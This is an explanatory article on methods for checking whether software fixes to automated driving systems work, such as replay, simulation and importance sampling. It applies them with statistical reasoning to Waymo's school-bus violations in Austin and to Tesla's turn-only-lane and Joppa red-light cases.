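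Suppose a company lists 40 intersections with worn turn arrows, picks 20 at random and gives its engineers recordings from only those 20. The old release fails on 20 of 100 passes in each group. If the new release fails on none of 100 passes at the engineers' intersections but on 18 of 100 at the others, the repair is local to the intersections the engineers worked with. If it fails on only 2 of 100 at the others, the network has probably become better at handling worn arrows in general.

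A held-out set loses its value once anyone uses its results to choose between versions. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an adaptation of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, with 719 scenes for training and 433 others for testing. The developers also used the test scenes to choose their training recipe and the final version of the network, which, as they acknowledge, makes those scenes a development set. The chosen version probably scores somewhat better on them than it would on fresh scenes, even though the network never trained on them.

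Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave the same warning about scenario tests in 2017. A developer can fit a system to the scenarios it has to pass. Even when developers take care to avoid this, the researchers considered passing to be weak evidence that the system would do as well elsewhere.

### Tesla's routes in six European cities

Tesla has driven fixed routes in Europe to support its requests for exemptions from European rules. Between 1 June and 27 November 2025, drivers trained by the company repeated one route in each of six cities. Tesla chose routes with many difficult situations close together and says it hadn't trained FSD on any of them.

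| City | Route length | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 56.8 km | 99 |
| Barcelona | 34.3 km | 184 |
| Copenhagen | 27.6 km | 32 |
| Munich | 34.3 km | 57 |
| Paris | 38.4 km | 105 |
| Rome | 30.5 km | 134 |

The 611 runs add up to about 22,900 km. Tesla divided each route into tests, such as passing through an intersection or responding to a traffic light. FSD failed a test if the driver took over to keep the car safe or to prevent a traffic violation.

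| Type of test | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 1 in 128 |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 1 in 40 |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1 in 94 |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 1 in 14 |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 1 in 14 |

Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests of all types. Trained drivers were there to take over, so that result applies to FSD and its drivers together.

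Every run covers the same intersections, so the fixed routes would suit a comparison of releases well. But Tesla doesn't name the releases or give separate results for them, although the runs lasted nearly six months. It also has no category for wrong-lane crossings, so the 572 intersection failures could include many kinds of error. The count also depends on when each driver decided to take over.

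Tesla's 95% interval for the intersection pass rate, 99.15% to 99.28%, is also too narrow because it assumes the 73,230 tests were independent. The drivers went through the same intersections repeatedly, averaging about 120 tests per run.

Tesla's daytime bus-lane results fall into six groups, apparently one per city. Drivers took over in 58 of 291 tests in one group and in none of 252 in another. The 291 tests appear to come from 97 runs with three bus-lane tests each, so a single spot where FSD failed on 60% of passes could account for all 58 failures. If so, four clean passes at that spot would be good evidence of a repair there, and few bus lanes would have a failure rate near the overall 1 in 14.

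European regulators also run their own tests. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD for the Netherlands in April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and checks of Tesla's data. RDW requires monthly reports instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD "without any relevant incidents", but the explanation doesn't define a relevant incident.

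AutoSpies' *BREAKING! France Flips To Yes* (2026) reports that France had the testing company UTAC carry out road tests in August and September, and that it says it will support approval at an EU committee meeting on 15 December. In Europe an authority tests every update before release and can refuse it (TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*). Such an authority could keep a set of test intersections secret and drive the old and new releases through them for each update.

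### Running the new release on old recordings

In log replay, engineers feed a recorded drive to the new release and look at the path it plans. They can test the release on every recorded failure the day it is ready, without sending out a car. The old and new releases receive exactly the same images, so their test conditions are matched more closely than those of two cars on a road can be.

In replay, however, the recorded images don't change when the new release steers differently. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second drifted left towards an opposing lane under the old release, and the new one steers 5 degrees further right. A real car would be 0.9 metres further right after one second and 1.7 metres after two, about half a lane. The recording still shows the view from the old path. Because its steering seems to have no effect, the new release may steer harder and harder, and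 engineers can't tell whether it would have done so on a road.

If the driver took over, a release that would have driven into oncoming traffic might instead appear to recover in replay. The rest of the recording follows the driver's corrected path, so each new image shows the car back in the correct lane.

Replay is therefore most reliable for the first decision, before the two paths separate. If the old release went straight from a turn-only lane, engineers can replay the drive up to that point and check whether the new release plans to turn, but not whether it would finish the turn in the correct lane.

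*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares planners' published scores on recorded scenes with their scores in the interactive simulator Bench2Drive. On recorded scenes, the planner UniAD scored 83.4 and the planner Hydra-MDP scored 86.5. In Bench2Drive, UniAD completed 16% of its drives successfully and Hydra-MDP completed 30%. Hydra-MDP did better on both, but it led by only about three points on recorded scenes, while its success rate in simulation was almost twice UniAD's. Two planners are too few to establish a pattern.

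### Rebuilding the scene

Once the new release steers the simulated car off the recorded path, engineers need images from places where the camera never was. One method, neural reconstruction, trains a model of the scene on the recorded footage. A computer can then render the view from the car's new position, feed it to the driving software, move the car accordingly and render the next view.

The further the simulated car moves from the recorded path, the more of the scene the model has to fill in. If the camera saw a parked van only from behind, the model has to guess what the front looks like, and the simulated car may drive past it. *RECAST* (2026) tested the same planner in 16-second runs with several ways of rendering other vehicles, and the results differed. A simulated collision may therefore be caused by a badly rendered vehicle rather than by the planner.

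Other traffic raises a similar problem. In the simulator used for *Lao Siji*, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. If the new release waits three seconds longer at a stop line, the recorded car behind may drive into it, a crash that a real driver would almost certainly have avoided. Reactive simulators give the other cars a model of driver behaviour, so that they brake or change lanes in response, but the result then depends on that model. If simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, a car that turns into an opposing lane may avoid a crash in simulation that could happen on the road.

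The scoring also has to penalise the failure being tested. A run in *Lao Siji* scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres outside its route corridor. A lane is typically about 3.5 metres wide, so a car could cross an intersection in the neighbouring opposing lane, hit nothing and still get full marks.

Before testing a repair in simulation, engineers should run the old release in the rebuilt scene. If it failed on six of ten passes at the real intersection but never fails in 100 simulated ones, the simulator is probably missing whatever caused the error, and a clean result for the new release would not be evidence that the repair worked.

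### How well simulation matches the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't happen on the road. Failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to a physical vehicle. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes.

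Errors in how a simulation models vehicle movement matter for turns. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared a simulation with a real vehicle, evidently a small one, whose left turns had a radius of only 1.79 metres. The simulated vehicle's left turns were 0.81 metres tighter, and its right turns were 0.16 metres tighter. Both errors disappeared in a partly virtual test that used the real vehicle. If the simulation of a full-sized car had a similar error, the car could turn left correctly in simulation but swing into the wrong lane on the road.

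*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better agreement between road and simulator. The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, rebuilt 138 real intersection events in a simulator. The correlation between the two was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear match, for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

They then added 781 events that they ran only in simulation, and estimated the real average as

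average of (F − βG) over the paired events + average of βG over the simulated-only events

where F is the measurement on the road, G is the same measurement in the simulator, and β sets how much weight the simulator gets. The paired events correct for the simulator's errors, and the extra simulated events reduce the effect of chance. For the closest distance, the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, the researchers would have needed 807 real events to match the precision they got from 138.

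Adding simulated-only events reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ²k/(k + n), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, n is the number of paired events and k is the number of simulated-only events. In a test with a four-legged robot, ρ was only 0.07, and the extra simulation barely reduced the variance.

Both driving measures are averages of ordinary behaviour, and Luo and colleagues say that rare outcomes and known failure modes need separate tests. A wrong-lane crossing either happens or doesn't, so a useful correlation would require it to happen in the same cases on the road and in simulation. If a simulator reproduced half of the real failures and added one false failure for each one it reproduced, the correlation would be about 0.5, and even unlimited simulation would reduce the real driving needed by only a quarter.

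Luo and colleagues also collected all their driving data with one version of the driving software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can match real driving for one version and fail to for the next. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it will miss the crash, however accurate it was for the old version. Each major release therefore needs some new paired drives.

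Simulation can give a better score to the release that performs worse on the road. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls such a reversal in ranking a "performance flip" and proposes that racing researchers report it.

### Making rare conditions common

Most simulated crossings are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling saves effort by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then giving each failure less weight. Unlike a search for failures, it produces an estimate of the failure rate:

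estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ × pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the probability of the run's conditions on real roads, and qᵢ is their probability in the simulation.

Suppose a lorry hides the lane arrow in one of 1,000 real crossings, and engineers include such a lorry in half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each failure with a lorry has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Ten such failures give

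10 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00002

or one failure per 50,000 crossings. Someone driving on real roads would need about 500,000 crossings to see ten failures and estimate the rate as precisely. In both cases, the 95% interval runs from about one per 104,000 to one per 27,000.

This saving applies only to failures with a lorry. The 500 runs without one have a weight of almost 2 each, so a single failure among them would raise the estimate by one per 500 crossings, a hundred times the original figure. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate without a lorry is still about one per 167 crossings. Engineers can treat the estimate of one per 50,000 as the total failure rate only if they have some other reason to believe that the car doesn't fail without a lorry.

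The estimate also depends on how common the condition is, which engineers have to measure on real roads. If lorries hide the arrow in one of every 300 crossings, the estimate becomes one per 15,000.

Importance sampling gets harder when a run contains many separate disturbances. The run's weight is then a product of many ratios, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, and colleagues published a way to limit this problem in *Nature* in 2023. Their simulated traffic behaves normally most of the time, and a trained network selects the few critical moments when another driver does something dangerous. They trained the network on data with the uneventful moments removed. They then tested an automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reported that their method evaluated it 1,000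 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

That work covered crashes caused by interactions with other drivers. Someone testing for misread arrows would instead have to vary the paint, the light and the view, which requires realistic camera images.

More recently, Luo and colleagues suggested treating road tests at deliberately chosen places as a form of importance sampling too. Suppose offset junctions make up 1% of crossings in ordinary driving, and a tester drives through them 500 times with five failures. That is a 1% failure rate at offset junctions, which implies one such failure per 10,000 ordinary crossings. Ordinary driving would take about 50,000 crossings to produce five. The tester needs to visit a representative sample of offset junctions, because testing only at the worst one would make the rate look too high.

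### New errors after retraining

Retraining can cause errors at unrelated junctions because a neural network uses many of the same adjustable numbers at every junction. The network can also learn too broad a rule from the new training examples. If engineers add thousands of clips of cars turning left from turn-only lanes, the car may start turning left from lanes that also allow traffic to go straight.

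A standing test set, which is a fixed collection of recorded and simulated scenes, can catch such errors. It includes every known failure and many ordinary crossings that the old release handled well. Engineers run each new release on the whole set and compare the results scene by scene.

Suppose the old release fails in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one fails in 90. The new release could have repaired 40 of the old failures and added 30 new ones. In that case, McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 14%, which is weak evidence of an overall improvement. The list of 30 newly failing scenes is more useful than the total. If 12 of them show the car entering an opposing lane at an offset junction, engineers have found a new failure mode and shouldn't treat the 40 repairs as making up for it.

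Some changes may be noise, because a simulator can give different results when it runs the same software twice. Engineers can measure this by running the old release twice. If about 25 scenes that passed the first time fail the second time, most of the 30 apparent new errors may be noise. The engineers should then rerun the scenes with those errors several times before attributing the errors to the update.

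A standing test set can reveal new errors only in the kinds of scene it contains. If 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary crossings produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 1,000 crossings, which still allows far too many drives into oncoming traffic. The set also becomes less useful as engineers repeatedly use its results to choose releases. They can add fresh recordings for each release and keep some hidden from the people who train the network. The old failures should stay in the set, because later training can bring back an error that earlier training removed.

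## Three fixes checked against what happened next

Only the company can run a standing test set or keep some intersections hidden from its engineers. Everyone else has to judge a fix mainly by what the cars do on the road afterwards. Three fixes have enough of a public record to try this: Waymo's fix for driving past stopped school buses, and Tesla's fixes for going straight from turn-only lanes and for running red lights at one intersection in Maryland. The school bus case has by far the best count of failures, though passing a school bus isn't a wrong-lane crossing and Waymo's cars don't rely on cameras alone.

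### Cameras on 519 school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing and the stop sign on its side (the stop arm) swung out. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who don't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

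After a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta in September 2025, Austin ISD searched its own footage for Waymos. By 20 November it had found 19 violations since the start of the school year. Its bus drivers had reported none of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

The district counts violations independently of Waymo, and the same cameras ran before and after Waymo's update, so the chance of catching a violation should have stayed about the same. But the count lags behind events. The district learned of three more violations in the two days before 20 November, although all 19 violations had happened by 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

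| Date | What happened | Violations in Austin so far |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year begins | 0 |
| Mid-September | Waymo widely installs a release with a fault that affects school buses | not known |
| 5 November | Waymo assures the district that it has updated its software; a staged update begins | 14 |
| 14 November | Last of five violations after that assurance | 19 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes the update on all affected cars | 19 |
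| 1 December | A car passes a bus that is loading students | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | 20 |
| 11, 12 and 19 December | Three more violations | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer | 24 |
| 14 January | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus | at least 26 |

Most of the 2025 dates come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and Austin ISD's letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The district described the 1 December case in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The other three December dates come from Particle.news's *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, and the March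 date comes from Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

The published totals differ slightly. School Transportation News gives 24 violations for mid-January, while *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 two weeks later. The table may also be missing violations from between 14 January and 25 March.

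### What Waymo repaired

Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. That change caused an error in another part of the software, which wrongly identified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Those cars drove on to make room while the bus's stop arm was still out.

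Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in how often cars passed school buses. The update gives waiting for the bus priority over moving out of the way. The December recall added no further repair, so the "after" period starts on 17 November, when Waymo finished the update.

The five violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November are therefore weaker evidence against the update than they seem. The district told Waymo that they proved the updates weren't working, but Waymo was still installing the update on its cars. Waymo's last citation for the old fault is dated 14 November, the same day as the last of the five violations, so that car had probably not received the update yet. Judging the other four would require knowing each car's software version. If Waymo gave the district the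 impression that every car already had the update, the assurance was wrong, but that wouldn't show that the update didn't work.

Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't established. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad. If the first was in May, it came three months before the faulty release.

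### Before and after 17 November

From 19 August to 14 November there were about 60 school days and 19 violations, or one every 3.2 school days. From 18 November to 14 January there were about 26 school days and six violations, or one every 4.3. The rate per school day fell by 27%. The school-day counts are estimates, based on weekdays minus the usual holidays.

If the update changed nothing, each of the 25 violations had a 26/86 chance, or about 30%, of falling in the later period. The exact test gives a 33% chance that six or fewer would fall there, so the drop could easily be luck. The later period also ends on the day of a violation, which is a poor way to choose an end date. If it ends at the winter holiday instead, it has four violations in about 19 school days, and the p-value is almost the same, at 32%.

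The 95% interval for the change runs from a 76% drop to a 90% rise. With 19 violations before the update, the drop would have been statistically significant only if there had been two or fewer in the next 26 school days. An update that halved the true rate would have produced a count that low only about 22% of the time. Waymo could have made a large improvement that this count was too small to detect.

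Waymo claimed such an improvement several times. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports its statement that the update had "meaningfully improved" performance, and The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026) quotes its claim of "material improvement". The violations that followed don't contradict this. If the update had halved the rate, we would expect about four violations in 26 school days, and six or more about 23% of the time. The district was also right that the changes "did not resolve the issue", because even at half the old rate, cars would still be driving past children getting off a bus.

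The record is also consistent with a stronger claim, that the update completely removed the fault Waymo had named. Suppose all 12 citations were in Austin and none of the six later violations had the same cause. Then the fault caused 12 violations in about 44 school days with the faulty release and none in the 26 school days after the update (the p-value is 0.4%). Other causes would account for seven violations in the 60 school days before the update and six in the 26 after it, a rise that could be chance (the p-value is 17%). Checking this would require knowing what caused each of the later violations, and so far only one has a detailed public account.

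### A wrong answer from Michigan

The account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. It published preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

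On the bus's camera, this violation would look just like the fault Waymo had repaired, because in both cases the car stops and then drives on too early. But the November update was meant to keep a car from deciding that it was in the way, and this car got a wrong answer from a human agent. Preventing a repeat might require giving the agent better images, or making the car wait as long as its own sensors detect flashing red lights. The district is right to count this violation, but the violation doesn't show whether the November update worked.

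NHTSA had asked about this step six weeks earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car pass one.

The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by September 2026. It has added the violation of 25 March to its investigation. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expects 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Either way, the final report is unlikely before 2027.

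In early December, before the January case, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on the buses' light patterns, so the later violations don't make it a failed test. It would have been a weak test anyway. If each car had passed a bus every four minutes, the two would have made 120 passes, and no failures in 120 passes would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at one per 40. A parking lot also has no traffic, and perhaps nothing that would lead a car to request remote help from Michigan.

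### How many buses did the cars meet?

School days are a crude measure of exposure, and it would be better to count the times a Waymo meets a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States, but there is no public figure for Austin.

If Waymo's service in Austin grew and its cars met 50% more stopped buses per school day after the update, the 27% fall in violations would be a 51% fall per encounter. If they met 27% fewer, perhaps because Waymo sent its cars along other streets during the school run, the rate per encounter would be unchanged and the update would have had no effect. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during those hours and Waymo refused, so its cars presumably still met some stopped buses, but we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

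In its December request, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With both answers, an analyst could calculate failures per encounter for each version.

The same gap affects Waymo's claim, reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. At the rate after the update, Waymo's cars would make about 40 in a 175-day school year, or roughly 0.6% of the total. They were better than the average driver only if they made up more than about 0.6% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo may know that share, but no one else can check the claim unless the company publishes it.

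### A recall query a year later

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it made them less frequent, because the period after it is much longer. If NHTSA's list runs from August 2025 to early November 2026, it covers about 60 school days before the update and 170 after it. At an unchanged rate, 74% of the incidents would fall in the later period. The rate per school day fell by about 65% if just over half did, and roughly tripled if 90% did. Knowing only that most came after the update doesn't show which of these happened, and NHTSA has kept the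 total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The list also contains only eight citations from Austin's school district, far fewer than the district's own count, so it isn't clear what NHTSA included.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is much better evidence of improvement than anything from the first winter. Austin has had about 95 school days since the end of March, and at the autumn 2025 rate there would have been about 30 violations. By the rule of three, zero violations in 95 school days puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at one per 32 school days, about a tenth of the earlier rate.

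This assumes that Waymo's cars still drive near school buses as often as they did and that the district still issues citations in the same way. Citations also miss some failures, since the first case Waymo found, in September 2025, never led to one. Any improvement would be due mostly to whatever Waymo changed later, because Austin's cameras were still recording violations four months after the November update. A good record since March therefore doesn't show whether that update was an adequate remedy, which is what NHTSA is asking.

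### Tesla's 2023 recall and the turn-only lane

In February 2023 Tesla recalled cars with FSD, then called FSD Beta, and used a software update as the remedy (recall 23V-085). The errors Tesla named in its filing included going straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by FSD in October 2025, and 11 of the reports it cited described a car that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane.

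Some of the 11 may describe incidents from before the 2023 update, because the inquiry also covers FSD (Beta). But the robotaxi filmed in Austin made the same kind of error in June 2025. Even though robotaxis may run slightly different software from owners' cars, it is hard to argue that Tesla had eliminated this error from its driving software.

We can't tell from the reports whether the error persisted or returned. The update may never have fully worked, or it may have worked until early 2024, when Tesla replaced its code for city driving with a single neural network. A correction written into the old code would not have carried over automatically. Tesla could find out by running the last release before the recall, the first one after it, and a current one on the same recorded approaches to turn-only lanes. If only the first release after the recall did well, the update fixed the error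 and a later release brought it back.

The reports also don't show whether the failure rate fell. According to Sawyer Merritt's figures, FSD drove 53 times as many miles in 2025 as in 2022, so even if the failure rate per mile had fallen by 98%, there would have been about as many failures in both years. With Tesla's own lower mileage for 2025, a 96% fall would have had the same result. A driver who reads that the error is "back" may therefore be using software that makes it far less often than the 2023 version did, or just as often.

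The distinction may matter less to a regulator. If Tesla's remedy was supposed to remove a safety defect, but the defect still occurs in a fleet many times larger, the public may face as many of these errors as before, even though each car is safer.

### One intersection in Joppa

Before it opened its inquiry, NHTSA found that several of the red-light incidents had happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. It worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the issue there. Its file doesn't record what Tesla did, when it did it, or whether the incidents stopped.

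The cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 25 red-light reports had been scattered at random over 100,000 equally busy signals, the chance that any two shared a signal would be about 0.3%. Uneven traffic and alert police officers raise that chance. Still, something about the intersection, such as the position of its signals or an error in its map entry, probably contributed.

The time Joppa must go without an incident to suggest that the fix worked depends on how often incidents happened before. If they averaged one every two months, then even without a fix there would be a 37% chance of no incidents in two months and a 5% chance of none in six. People noticed this intersection because it had several incidents, so the true average gap between them is probably longer than the record suggests, and an early period without incidents may be only regression to the mean. Driving through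 the intersection repeatedly would be a quicker test.

A long period without reports could also have causes other than better driving. Local owners who have heard about the light may brake before FSD can run it, and their interventions don't produce reports. Tesla could have changed the navigation so that cars take another road, or the road authority could have moved a signal. Tesla could rule out most of these explanations by publishing how many cars went through the intersection with FSD engaged, on which releases, and how often drivers took over.

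Even a fully confirmed repair in Joppa would be weak evidence that the problem is fixed elsewhere. If Tesla corrected a map entry, a car that misjudges a similar set of signals in Ohio will still misjudge them. If Tesla retrained the network on the Joppa recordings, the improvement might carry over, but somebody would have to test it at similar intersections that Tesla hasn't worked on. NHTSA already knew about the action in Joppa when it opened its inquiry into the whole fleet, so it evidently didn't consider that action enough.

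### How the three compare

| | Who counted the failures | What is known about exposure | How far the fix reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | A school district, with its own cameras | School days, but not encounters with stopped buses | It may have removed one cause; cars still passed buses in March 2026 |
| Tesla, turn-only lanes | Owners, journalists and Tesla, through its crash reports | Total miles, but not by release or intersection | It didn't prevent the error in later software |
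| Tesla, Joppa | NHTSA, with help from the Maryland authorities | Nothing public | One intersection at most, as far as anyone outside Tesla knows |

Austin is the only case where an outsider can calculate a rate before and after the fix. This is largely an accident, because the district had bought its bus cameras to fine human drivers and happened to have them running when Waymo's cars arrived. The published count from the buses includes only the cars that broke the law. A city that wanted a similar record of wrong-lane crossings could use a fixed camera above a junction, which films every car that goes through. The city could then count correct crossings as well as failures, without asking the company how many crossings its cars had made.
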